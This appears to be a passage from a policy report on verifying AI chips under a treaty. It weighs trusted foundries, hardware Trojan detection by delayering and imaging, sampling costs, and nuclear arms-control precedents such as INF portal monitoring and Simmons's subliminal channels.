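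Setting the standard of proof for the new method is harder. The Pentagon told its inspector general that it could not plan a transition until quantifiable assurance had proved at least as protective as the trusted foundry. A congressional committee worried that this standard was impossible to meet, because it is so difficult to prove that any security model works. The worry was reasonable, since the Pentagon had never had such proof for accreditation. Rival states could easily end up in the same dispute, with each demanding stronger proof for the other's preferred method than for its own.

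### The guidance of August 2026

The current American position combines the two approaches. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists two reports on custom chips, both dated 25 August 2026. One is a catalog of threats in 18 categories, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The other gives best practices for the first of three levels of assurance. The level depends on how much a failure would harm the country and how critical the chip is to the system around it.

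Rambus, an American chip security company, has published a detailed account of the best practices. Military programs still have to use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver. They should add their own checks if any part of development or manufacturing happens outside the accredited process. The threats include tampering during testing, packaging, delivery and "personalization", when a chip receives its own data, such as an identity. Program offices judge each threat by the access, technology and investment an attacker would need, the value of the attack, and how precisely the attacker could aim it.

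Treaty negotiators could borrow the list of threats, but they would have to extend it. According to Rambus, the guidance is mainly for single-die packages and excludes the firmware that runs on the chip. AI accelerators usually combine several dies in one package, and inspectors would have to check their firmware too. The first level also covers only systems whose failure would leave essential capabilities intact. Negotiators might well consider an arms-control agreement more critical than that, and NSA has not yet published the two higher levels for custom chips.

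### What a treaty could borrow

American accreditation would give China almost no assurance. A clearance shows that Washington considers a worker loyal, which would give a Chinese official reason to expect the worker to follow Washington's orders. The NSA, which allegedly tried to obtain the keys in Gemalto's SIM cards, helped found the program and writes its guidance. American inspectors would have equally little reason to rely on a Chinese program with the same rules.

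The program's secrecy would also cause trouble. It exists largely to keep foreigners away from designs and production, and some of the measures Coleman's panel describes admit only US persons. For two rival states to observe the factory, it would have to let in people these rules exclude.

The program would be more useful for the inspector's own equipment. Baker and colleagues list it as one possible source of hardware for the verifier. Inspectors need far fewer devices than a data center has accelerators, and a device that sends challenges and checks signatures can use an older process. The program handles small orders and older technology best. The United States could use it to make sure nobody had tampered with its instruments before they left for China.

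China would still be reluctant to plug an American instrument into its accelerators. It could ask to take apart instruments chosen at random from a delivery, or insist on placing its own device between the instrument and the chip. Either would add to the cost, and the American accreditation would not help persuade China that the instrument was safe.

The most transferable lesson may be the risk of relying on one supplier. The Pentagon let itself become dependent on IBM, and when IBM sold its factories, the Pentagon had to continue with whoever bought them. The parties to an agreement that named a single foundry would face the same problem if the foundry changed owners, fell behind or closed. They could require notice of any sale and qualify a second factory in advance, though a second factory would mean paying for two sets of guards, assessors and records.

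## Imaging finished chips: whether inspection can replace trust in the factory

Clearances, guards and production records can only help an inspector judge the factory. He could instead photograph the circuits of finished chips and compare the pictures with the design. If he could do this well enough, it would matter much less who owned the factory or which government had vetted its workers.

Pictures can reveal an altered circuit, including a random number generator that the factory has weakened. They don't help find chips that the factory left out of the record or keys that it copied, since copying a key leaves no mark on the chip. Flashbots therefore treats secure key creation as a precondition for inspection. Infineon's identity-card chips would also have passed inspection, because they were working as designed when they made weak keys.

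### A search for 40 planted changes

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Endres Puschner and colleagues tested how well such a comparison works. One researcher altered chip layouts, and others searched for the changes with a scanning electron microscope, which uses a beam of electrons to show much finer detail than an ordinary microscope can. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office took part in the research.

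The team could not build Trojans into finished chips, so it altered the design files instead. Thorben Moos had designed several chips during his doctoral research and had them manufactured, so the team had both the chips and their files. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Moos made very small changes to the files so that the real chips no longer matched them. Those searching for the changes did not know what they were or where. Altering the file rather than the chip should make little difference to a comparison of the two.

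The searchers prepared the chips with chemical and mechanical methods and took several thousand images of the lowest layers, which contain the standard cells, ready-made blocks that each carry out a logical operation. Software laid the images over the layout and compared the two cell by cell.

The chips came from four process generations: 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers. The search found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were subtle and all at 28 nanometers. It also flagged 500 untouched cells among more than 1.5 million, or about one in 3,000.

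Puschner said the results justified cautious optimism, which seems fair. The misses were all on the smallest chip, where a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells. His colleague Steffen Becker said that using electron microscopes made specifically for imaging chips, in a clean room, would raise the detection rate.

The false alarms could become a bigger problem on an AI accelerator. At the same rate, a chip with a billion standard cells would produce more than 300,000, and someone would have to check each one. The search also covered only the lowest layers, so it could not have detected a change to the wiring higher up.

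The team published its images, layouts and software for other researchers to use. Becker thought machine learning could probably improve the software enough to catch the three changes it had missed. But some alterations leave the visible layout unchanged, and Flashbots notes that Trojans become harder to detect as features get smaller.

### Delayering and the gap to current chips

Puschner's method is a form of delayering, in which a laboratory removes a chip's layers one by one and photographs each. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 publications on recovering circuits from hardware and shows how much work a complete examination takes.

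The laboratory often begins by cutting one chip through from top to bottom to learn the material and thickness of each layer. It then opens the package of the next chip. Acid dissolves most plastic packages, but a package with several dies under a metal lid may need milling. Technicians remove each layer by etching, polishing or bombarding it with ions. They have to keep the surface flat and stop before they damage the layer below.

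The microscope can photograph only a small tile at a time, so software joins the overlapping tiles into a picture of each layer and aligns the layers. It then identifies the wires and transistors and works out the netlist, a list of the logic gates and the connections between them. Mistakes carry over from one step to the next, and a layer can't be photographed again once it has been polished away, so perfect results require several copies of the same chip. Karadağ and colleagues also expect people to keep correcting the software's output by hand.

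The equipment for preparing and imaging samples costs millions of dollars. A precise electron microscope alone can cost hundreds of thousands, according to Flashbots.

Public research is well behind the factories. Most of the publications that give a process generation deal with 180 to 28 nanometers, which the industry introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four address FinFETs, the transistors that arrived around 2012 and are used at 22 nanometers and below. None address the type that began to replace FinFETs around 2022. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly verify chips from the current generations. Huawei's 910C is made at 7 nanometers, a much more advanced process than those most of this research covers.

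Governments may be able to do more than the publications suggest. According to the review, these methods are used in practice mainly for national security and supply-chain work because they are so expensive. Companies such as TechInsights also photograph the circuits of recent chips for paying customers, and TechInsights found TSMC's silicon inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. But recognizing whose die is in a package is much easier than checking every gate on it. An intelligence agency that could check every gate would also have to persuade a rival state of its findings, possibly without revealing its methods.

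Published research does not yet offer a method that both states could use. Karadağ and colleagues tested all 30 of the tools, image collections and other materials that researchers had published with their papers, and could reproduce the key results with only seven. Rival laboratories would need to do better, because one side's finding would carry little weight if the other could not reproduce it from the same images.

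### X-rays and infrared light

Puschner and colleagues said that delayering, which means stripping a chip layer by layer, takes a long time. They thought X-ray methods were more promising for the future, though still at an early stage. X-rays pass through the whole chip, so they don't require delayering. These comments appear in a discussion under *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on Flashbots' forum.

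The sharpest of these methods is ptychography, which records how X-rays scatter as they pass through the chip and computes its three-dimensional structure from the patterns. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* reports that until recently it could resolve details of about 15 nanometers, too coarse for the smallest transistors. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, describe a resolution of 4 nanometers. They acknowledge that such methods are too slow for large-scale chip inspection, and they are looking for ways to reduce radiation damage.

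It also takes an X-ray source that laboratories rarely have. Ptychography at a scale of 10 nanometers typically requires a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that fills a building, according to *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022).

Ptychography takes about three hours to image 20 cubic micrometers, according to the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang in *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*. Suppose a chip's root of trust is one millimeter square and its circuitry is 5 micrometers deep, which makes 5 million cubic micrometers. Imaging it at that speed would take roughly 86 years.

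X-ray equipment that fits in an ordinary laboratory is faster but produces much less sharp images. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes a scan of about 1,200 cubic micrometers of a 130-nanometer chip in just over ten hours, and estimates that less than two hours would have given similar quality. At those speeds, the same block would take between about 11 months and five years, and the images would still be too coarse for an AI accelerator. According to the paper, the industry has no great option for rapid in-house imaging below 500 nanometers that leaves the chip intact.

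Negotiators should also ask whether a chip will still work after an inspection that a laboratory calls "non-destructive". The 2022 spectrometer design is for a laboratory X-ray method in which preparation stops the chip from working. Its designers call the method non-destructive because they can repeat the measurement. The chip could not go back to the data center, but the other side could examine it again, which polishing away its layers would prevent.

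Infrared inspection is the only one of the three methods that an inspector could plausibly use on every chip. Silicon is transparent to infrared light with a wavelength above roughly 1,000 nanometers, so a camera can image a chip through its back when it is already on its circuit board. Huang's automated machine images a square millimeter in seconds and a whole chip in minutes, and simpler versions are cheap to build.

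Huang's images have a resolution of only about one micrometer, more than a hundred times coarser than ptychography. On chips made with a 130-nanometer process, he has a reasonable chance of counting all the gates. On 22-nanometer chips, he can only rule out hidden logic larger than a couple of dozen flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. The images don't show individual transistors and show little of the upper wiring.

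Huang would therefore combine the images with scan chains, which are test paths that link a chip's registers and let a tester load patterns and read the results. An altered circuit could detect the test and return correct results while it ran, but this would take extra gates, and the infrared image limits how many could be hidden. On the most advanced chips, Huang expects that he could reliably see a Trojan only if it used hundreds of gates, so designers would have to make sure that a Trojan needed that many.

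In May 2026, Huang used the method to check a 22-nanometer security chip for hidden memory. His post, *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust*, shows that infrared images can rule out an extra block of memory, but not a single row that someone with special privileges at the factory added to an existing block. He says one row might be enough to hold a copy of a cryptographic key, and he would use an electron microscope to follow up on anything suspicious.

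Huang mainly has in mind small security chips, which can use older manufacturing processes. An accelerator would also need an exposed, polished back to be imaged, but many have a lid or cooling plate there. Flashbots adds that an exposed back rules out common anti-tamper coatings. An inspector might prefer the coating, because an inspected state that controls the building would have many opportunities to tamper with the chips.

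### How many chips to destroy

If the laboratory has to destroy each chip it examines, the inspector can only check a sample. If the factory has altered a fraction *f* of the chips, then *n* randomly chosen chips are all unaltered with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of catching at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

With *f* = 1 percent and *n* = 299, the chance that every sample is clean is 0.99^299, or just under 5 percent, so the inspector has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one bad chip. The table uses a delivery of 100,000 chips and Baker and colleagues' assumed price of $30,000 per H100. Newer accelerators may cost more, and the table leaves out the cost of laboratory work.

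| Share altered | Altered chips | Samples for a 95 percent chance | Price of destroyed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 5,000 | 59 | $1.8 million |
| 1 percent | 1,000 | 299 | $9.0 million |
| 0.1 percent | 100 | 2,995 | $89.9 million |

The whole delivery would cost $3 billion, so 299 samples would add 0.3 percent to the cost. An inspector probably needs no more than 299, because the projects that Baker and colleagues want to verify use thousands of chips, and a hundred altered chips would not be enough for one.

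The inspected state is in a harder position if it buys foreign chips, because one accelerator with a hidden function, in the right rack, might be enough to steal a valuable model. If only one chip among 100,000 is altered, destroying 2,995 for inspection gives just a 3 percent chance of finding it. Flashbots suggests assigning chips to buyers at random, so that the maker cannot aim an altered chip at a particular customer. A government could do something similar by shuffling its purchases among data centers. Flashbots would also let whistleblowers name particular chips for testing, since one good tip could be more useful than thousands of random samples.

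The inspector has to choose the samples himself, whether he takes them from the delivery or, as some proposals suggest, during production. A factory that knew which chips he would take could make sure those were clean.

Altering just a few chips is also expensive for the factory. It prints the circuits from masks, and a changed mask alters every die printed from it. To keep the altered share at 1 percent, the factory would probably need a second mask for at least one layer and a separate production run. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks, because the change requires several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail. A government could order them all to keep quiet, but any of them might still talk.

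The formula assumes that the laboratory recognizes every altered chip it examines. The three misses at 28 nanometers are a reason to doubt this, and examining more chips would probably not help. If the software cannot tell an altered cell from the original in one chip, it will probably miss the same alteration in the next copy. The inspector could then destroy the whole delivery without finding the alteration.

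### Faster delayering

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to the toolmaker ASML, which Baker and colleagues cite. They worry that an examination could reveal a Trojan too late, and suggest three ways to work in parallel. The laboratory could strip many copies of a chip, each down to a different layer, and scan all the layers at once. It could also scan the same layer of several chips together, which helps remove noise. Within one layer, it could use many electron beams or cut the chip into slices. Some mask-making machines already have 260,000 beams.

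All of this requires more equipment, and some of it requires more chips. Baker and colleagues note the added expense but don't estimate it. Splitting the layers among different chips also weakens the sampling. Suppose the factory has altered 1 percent of the chips and the change shows in only one of 100 layers. If each sample reveals a single layer, about one sample in 10,000 will show the change. A 95 percent chance of finding it would take about 30,000 chips, worth roughly $900 million. Splitting the layers is much more useful when every chip comes from the same masks, because every chip then has the same change.

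Baker and colleagues also suggest saving time by scanning only certain components, such as the hardware security module that holds the key. This is sensible for an inspector who wants to know whether attestations are accurate, provided he also checks how the module connects to the rest of the chip. It would be less useful to an inspected state that feared spying, because a hidden function could be almost anywhere on the chip.

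### What to compare the images with

Puschner's team knew what its chips should look like because Moos had designed them. An inspector without such a reference could compare the chips with one another and look for any that differ. Flashbots points out that this would find nothing if all the chips had the same Trojan, which is what a changed mask would produce.

The inspector therefore needs a trustworthy reference, and Baker and colleagues divide the comparison into two parts. The chip has to match the layout that the factory or designer declares, and that layout has to match the logic that experts have reviewed. For the second part, the inspector could work out the circuit from the layout. He could also rerun the design software to see whether it produces the same layout, but the software may not give the same result twice, and a single design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.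 Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned layout with its description in a hardware language as an unsolved problem.

Secrecy makes this harder, because foundries' contracts usually keep designers from publishing their layouts. The most advanced process that Flashbots mentions as having a public design kit is 130 nanometers. Making a chip there can cost 20 times as much as at 28 nanometers, so nobody would build a competitive AI accelerator that way.

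Flashbots proposes that the foundry show the confidential files to a small committee, which would confirm that the layout follows from the published netlist and that an image of a real chip matches the layout. After the committee had checked a few chips this way, other laboratories could use those images as the reference for the rest. One honest member would be enough to expose a false claim, but in this version the foundry picks the members. Under an agreement, each state would presumably insist on naming its own members.

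The foundry might still refuse. Flashbots warns that a company that keeps its layouts secret probably does not want images that provably resemble them circulating, and that TSMC or Samsung could deny their best processes to designers who took part. If the chips came from Huawei and SMIC, the images would give American experts a detailed view of a Chinese accelerator. Any complete delayering would expose the design this way, with or without a committee, so the inspected state would want it done in a laboratory from which no images could be removed.

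### A destroyed chip as evidence

Suppose a laboratory in the inspecting state announces that one of its 299 samples contained a Trojan, and the accused government replies that the photographs show some other chip. Before the examination, the sample could have answered a challenge with its attestation key, but the examination destroyed it and only the photographs remain. Flashbots worries that someone could frame an honest manufacturer this way. A guilty manufacturer could also use the government's argument to dismiss a genuine finding.

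Participants in the workshop on Flashbots' forum considered stopping the process halfway and keeping what remained of the chip as evidence. They saw that a half-destroyed chip might no longer be able to prove its identity, and suggested a hardware watermark that would survive. They also proposed doing the analysis in public, somewhat like a vote recount. According to the notes, the group did not arrive at a complete protocol.

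Some of the group's ideas were meant to catch laboratories that do careless work. The manufacturer could slip deliberately altered chips into the samples and commit in advance to a list of them, which it would reveal afterwards. A laboratory that reported no problems would then have to explain why it missed the altered chips. But this requires the manufacturer to make altered chips, which creates new opportunities for cheating. It is also unclear what should happen if a laboratory flags a chip that is not on the list.

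Flashbots mentions microscopes that sign their own images. This would make the images harder to forge, but a factory has to make the microscope and its key, and the other side would have the same doubts about that factory as about the one that makes the chips.

The electronic chip ID might make it harder to frame the manufacturer. A laboratory could probably photograph the fuses that store the ID along with the rest of the circuit, and read the ID from the same images. A forger would then need a real altered chip with the right ID, or convincing fake images of one.

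A different laboratory could also check the accusation by examining a second sample from the same delivery, for another $9 million. If 1 percent of the chips are altered, a sample of 299 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. This check works poorly for rare alterations, because a clean second sample could mean either that the accusation was false or that the sample missed the altered chips.

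The simplest arrangement is probably for both sides to stay with the chip from selection to the last image. They would watch it answer a challenge, open it together and each keep a copy of the images. Neither side could then easily swap the sample, though they might still disagree about what a blurred cell showed. They would also have to remove the chip's identity from the record, because anyone who had extracted its key could otherwise use it to impersonate the destroyed chip.

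## Nuclear arms control: inspectors at a missile factory and jointly built instruments

Rival states have let each other's inspectors live beside their weapons factories. From 1988, American inspectors watched what left a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, and Soviet inspectors watched a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. Engineers have also tried for decades to build measuring instruments that both a nuclear weapon's owner and a foreign inspector could trust. Joint observation of a chip factory would need people at the site and instruments that both sides trusted.

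### The right to watch a factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20 missiles in May 1991, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency.

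The two states also had to make sure that nobody built more of the banned missiles. Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The Americans worried that an SS-20 might leave the plant inside an SS-25 canister, because the two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railcars, according to the history's chapter on the two plants, the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The clearest difference was in the second stage, which was 2.87 meters long on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters on the SS-25.

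The American negotiators therefore insisted on permanent monitoring, according to the National Academies Press' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*. Article XI of the treaty gave each side the right to keep up to 30 inspectors at one plant, around the clock, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence but not enter the plant. If the Soviet Union assembled no similar missiles for 12 consecutive months after the second year, both sides would lose the right.

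The United States made no missile that resembled a banned one, but for reciprocity it opened the gate of Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna to inspectors. The plant had produced rocket motors for the banned Pershing II.

### What the inspectors could and could not see

The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, sets out the procedure at the main gate.

1. The host declares any shipment large and heavy enough to contain a banned missile, or the longest stage of one, before it reaches the gate.
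2. The inspectors may weigh and measure any vehicle that leaves. They must let it go if it is too small or too light.
3. If the host declares that a large vehicle carries no missile, the inspectors may look for containers that could hold one. The host then has to show that these contain something else.
4. If the host declares a missile, the inspectors may measure its canister and make an image of the contents. Eight times a year they may look inside an open canister, but the missile stays where it is.

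At Votkinsk, the Americans installed television cameras, traffic gates and infrared devices that measured the outlines of trucks and railcars. The Soviet inspectors at Magna began with a measuring tape and a fixed rod, according to the history on the Federation of American Scientists site. They checked whether a load was more than 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters across, the dimensions of the Pershing II's first stage. Each week 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left the plant, but few could have carried anything that size.

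The protocol also dealt with mistrust of the inspectors' equipment. The host could examine it on arrival, in front of the inspectors, until both sides were satisfied that it could do nothing unrelated to the treaty. Between inspections, the equipment stayed in tamper-proof containers in a room that neither side could open alone. At the factory gate, the inspectors could use devices to authenticate their data, and the host could not interfere with the installed equipment. Both sides signed the measurements. Each also kept an original of the monthly report, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*.

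The Americans lived on about two and a half acres outside the Soviet plant. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who also took shifts watching the gate, recalled that they had to ask a day in advance to leave this area and that the hosts often refused. Escorts accompanied them whenever they went out.

### What the monitoring cost

The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) estimates that the United States spent $45 million to $50 million setting up its post at Votkinsk and another $10 million to $20 million a year running it. At those rates, 13 years of monitoring one gate would cost between $175 million and $310 million in 1990 dollars.

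Being inspected cost the United States more. Setting up the Soviet post at Magna cost it $105 million to $110 million, and hosting the inspectors cost $20 million to $30 million a year. The largest expense was reportedly about $100 million to secure communications in the surrounding area so that the inspectors could not gather information unrelated to the treaty. The inspectors' housing complex cost only $1.6 million, which the Soviets had to pay.

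These figures are rough. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991) notes that agencies did not always record treaty costs separately and that the totals exclude the salaries of full-time military personnel. But the figures suggest that a state hosting inspectors at a chip factory should budget for protecting whatever is nearby, which could cost more than the inspection itself.

### The CargoScan dispute

The Americans brought a large X-ray machine called CargoScan to Votkinsk to tell an SS-20 from an SS-25 without opening every canister. A cable pulled the railcar through the machine, which measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the machine cost roughly $40 million, including research, and its designers meant it to distinguish the missiles without revealing sensitive details of the SS-25.

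Soviet negotiators had proposed imaging devices during the treaty talks. In December 1989, the two governments signed a long memorandum on installing and using CargoScan, according to the history on the Federation of American Scientists site. American technicians installed the X-ray source in January 1990, tested the machine and declared it ready.

In late February, Soviet officials objected to storing data on magnetic tape, to the procedures for joint operation and to the X-ray safety rules. According to the account on the Federation of American Scientists site, a railcar carrying a missile left the plant on 1 March. The American commander asked to scan it and the Soviet officials refused. Both sides agreed to keep it in a building in the American compound while their governments discussed the problem.

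On the evening of 9 March, the Soviet officials announced they were taking the railcar away. The commander protested and used his right to have the canister opened. Two more missiles left later that day after the Americans inspected the railcars by hand, again without a scan. The US secretary of state complained to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both capitals spent five days at the plant. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what CargoScan could do under the memorandum. CargoScan was scanning railcars by the end of March.

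Lifflander (2015), in The Moscow Times, calls the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. According to the Congressional Budget Office, Moscow feared that the X-rays might reveal secrets of the SS-25. The worry was understandable, since a tape would have let American analysts study any such details at leisure. But the Soviet side had already accepted the machine in principle, which shows how much two states can still dispute after signing a detailed text.

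Negotiators of a chip agreement could settle some of this in advance by agreeing on what each instrument records, who keeps the recording and who decides that the instrument is ready. They should also decide what happens to the goods during a dispute. If a factory shipped 100,000 accelerators a year at $30,000 each, holding its output for eight days would delay deliveries worth about $66 million.

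The monitoring continued after the dispute and after the Soviet Union collapsed. It ended at both plants on 31 May 2001, when the 13 years ran out, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*. American inspectors then stayed at Votkinsk under START, a later treaty on long-range weapons. Russia had a similar option but did not use it, the Arms Control Association reports. In October 2009, the two governments agreed on how to close the Votkinsk post, according to a diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009).

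Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the strongest verification systems for nuclear treaties, including the INF system, have had no known major failures, and that states accepted them after trying weaker or narrower ones. For example, inspectors went to plants for intermediate-range missiles before plants for long-range ones. An AI agreement might likewise begin with a limited system that both sides could strengthen later.

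### Why a key is harder to monitor than a missile

The inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for a large object, the SS-20 missile. It was too big to leave unnoticed, it had only a few possible exits, and its presence alone would have proved a violation. At a chip factory, the forbidden thing may be information, such as copies of secret keys. If each key is 32 bytes long, copies of 100,000 keys take up 3.2 megabytes, about as much as one phone photo, and a worker could copy a single key onto a scrap of paper.

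Timing also matters more for chip keys than it did for missiles. When CargoScan was unavailable, the American commander could have the canister opened and still learn what was inside. But if inspectors miss the moment when someone copies a key, opening the chip later will not reveal the copying.

Inspectors would therefore have to watch the test floor where chips get their keys, whereas the inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna never went inside the plants. The chip inspectors would also have to avoid seeing the keys, because an inspector who saw a key would have a copy of it, and the inspected state could accuse him of forging attestations.

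Monitoring a gate is more useful against chips that the factory leaves out of the record, because those chips, like missiles, are physical objects. But they are much smaller. A standard wafer holds about 60 dies the size of an H100's, so 5,000 working dies would fit on about 84 wafers if every die worked. Factories carry wafers in boxes of 25, and four boxes would fit in the back of a car. Guards would have to search nearly every vehicle, not just the few that could hold a missile.

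Inspectors at a gate also learn nothing about a factory that the state has not declared. Baker notes that inspections designed around declared nuclear facilities repeatedly failed to find secret ones. A leading-edge chip factory is much harder to hide than a room of centrifuges, but a small packaging and test plant might not be.

### Signed data from the other side's territory

Long before the INF Treaty, American researchers were working on a problem closer to attestation. A treaty limiting underground nuclear tests could let each state place seismometers on the other's territory. The host state might replace the signals of a forbidden explosion with a recording of a quiet day, and the monitoring state might use its equipment to send home something other than seismic data.

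Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, spent years on this problem. Encrypting the data would have stopped the host from forging it, but the host would not have known what was leaving the country. His solution separated authentication from secrecy by having the station send its readings unencrypted, followed by a code that proved where they came from.

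In the first version, the station and the monitoring state shared one secret key, which the station used to compute the code. The host could read the data, but the code looked like random bits and might have contained a hidden message. The monitoring state could hand over each key after retiring it so the host could check the old codes, but by then any hidden message would already have been sent.

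Public-key signatures worked better. The secret key *sk* stays inside the sealed station, deep in a borehole, and the host receives only the public key. The host can therefore check each signature before passing the data on, but cannot forge one. If anyone dug toward the station to steal the key, the seismometers would probably record the digging.

A subtler problem remained, because in some signature schemes one message has several valid signatures. If there are four, the station can send two hidden bits by choosing among them, and the host will find each signature correct. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. He came across it while studying an American plan from the late 1970s to move 100 missiles among 1,000 silos. Soviet sensors would have reported how many silos were full without revealing which ones. Ten hidden bits would have been enough to reveal a missile's location, since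 they can distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

The host can rule out this particular channel by requiring a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message. An inspected state that used foreign accelerators would have good reason to demand the same for attestations. With a common signature type that uses a fresh random number each time, an altered chip could hide about 32 bytes in every answer. If 100,000 chips each answered one challenge a day, they could leak 3.2 megabytes daily. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 800 years, but a single answer could leak an encryption key.

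Simmons also noted that a monitoring state that installed *sk* could keep a copy and forge evidence of an explosion, so an accused host could dismiss even genuine evidence as a forgery. To prevent this, he proposed that the host, the monitoring state and possibly a third party each put their own signing key into the station. A record would count only if it carried every signature, so nobody could forge one without the others' keys.

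The same idea would suit an AI chip, which could carry one key from each side. But Simmons's stations depended on each party trusting its own signing device and on the seal around all the devices. A single factory that makes the whole chip might be able to read every key in it.

### Instruments that may show only a red or green light

Measurements of a nuclear warhead are secret, unlike a seismometer's readings. In 1996, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative to find a way for the agency to verify plutonium from dismantled weapons. IAEA inspectors needed to know whether a sealed container held more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium. The two countries could not let them see the radiation spectrum, which might reveal how the weapon worked.

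The answer was an information barrier, a set of electronics and shielding between the detector and the inspector. The instrument takes the full measurement, compares it with agreed limits and shows only a green or red light. The owner worries that the barrier will leak the measurement, while the inspector worries that the light will turn green whatever is in the container.

Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov built one such instrument, the AVNG, with support from American laboratories. Building the instrument in the host country made it easier for Russia to certify that it would not leak secrets. To reassure the inspectors, the designers gave it two modes. In open mode, it measured unclassified plutonium and displayed all the data, so inspectors could check that the lights matched the data. In secure mode, it showed only the lights.

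The laboratory demonstrated both modes to Russian and American experts in June 2009, seven years after the initiative ended without any inspections. Testing in open mode helps detect faults and crude fraud, but it is less effective against a hidden circuit that gives correct results in open mode and false ones in secure mode. An altered accelerator could similarly work normally until it received a secret signal.

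Britain began similar work in 2007 with Norway, an unusual partner because it had no nuclear weapons. In an exercise in Norway in 2009, the Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state and the British played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source replaced plutonium, so nobody risked revealing a real secret. Engineers from both countries designed the information barrier together and kept it simple, because neither side could expect the other to trust a device it had supplied alone.

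After the two sides design an instrument together, someone still has to build it, so specialists in warhead verification often propose random selection. The host builds several copies. The inspector randomly picks one to measure the warhead and takes others home to take apart. The host keeps the copy that measured the warhead, because it may have stored secret information.

Suppose the host builds ten copies of an instrument and secretly alters one. If the inspector picks one at random to use and takes apart the other nine, there is a 1 in 10 chance that he uses the altered copy. Otherwise, it is among the nine he takes apart. If the host alters two, the inspector is certain to take apart at least one of them. To keep cheating, the host would need the 1 in 10 chance to come up at every inspection, and the probability of that happening three times in a row is 1 in 1,000.

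Random selection would work for the instruments in a chip factory or an inspector's kit, provided that the laboratory can recognize an alteration. Copies of an instrument are interchangeable, so the laboratory can learn a lot about one copy by taking apart others. Random selection helps less with the accelerators themselves, because each chip has its own key, and examining nine chips cannot show whether somebody copied the key of a tenth.

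### Simple, old or no electronics

The proviso about recognizing an alteration is hard to satisfy. A later review of the field concluded that there is no accepted method for proving that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities, which is a stronger claim than that laboratories miss some Trojans. A test shows only how a device responds to the inputs tried, and an image shows only the features the microscope can resolve, so neither can rule out a weakness that nobody thought to look for. After decades of work with devices much simpler than an AI accelerator, nuclear specialists can make an instrument harder to corrupt, but they cannot certify it as clean.

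One response is to use electronics so old that their designers could hardly have hidden a function in them to subvert warhead inspections. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a prototype information barrier built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. The chip has only about 3,500 transistors, which are large enough to see with an ordinary microscope, and enthusiasts have mapped all of them from photographs.

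The argument depends on the chip really being old. A state could put a modern chip into a 1970s package, so inspectors would still have to open samples. They would also have to examine the detector, the memory and the power supply, which may be new. But this would be far more manageable than examining a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

An old processor might be able to check an accelerator's signature, even though it can't train an AI model. If each check took a minute, ten such processors working around the clock could check 100,000 chips in about a week. The inspector could then trust his own device more than the chip it was checking.

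Another response is to avoid electronics. In 2014, Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed comparing a warhead with a known genuine one using detectors in which neutrons form visible bubbles. The owner secretly loads two sets of detectors with bubbles in advance, so that a genuine warhead brings each set to the same agreed total. Suppose a genuine warhead adds 300 bubbles and the agreed total is 1,000. The owner loads both sets with 700, so two genuine warheads both give 1,000 and the inspector never learns the number 300.

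If the second warhead is a fake that adds only 200, the owner could load one set with 800 to hide this. But the inspector decides at random which set goes with which warhead. If he puts the set with 800 beside the genuine warhead, the totals are 1,100 and 900, and the fraud is obvious. The owner has a 50 percent chance of being caught each time.

The method needs no hidden computation, so neither side has to trust a processor. It does need a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, which is difficult to arrange. A chip's key has no physical quantity to compare, because it is a random number and looks as genuine as any other.

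## Proposals for jointly observed enrollment of AI chips

No treaty yet lets rival states watch a factory make AI chips. Researchers have begun to describe what such a treaty could require of a foundry, usually in a few pages of a longer work on verification. They largely agree on using inspectors, cameras and chip counts. They give much less detail about the step in which a chip gets its key, when a dishonest factory has its best opportunity to cheat.

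### What the proposals ask of a foundry

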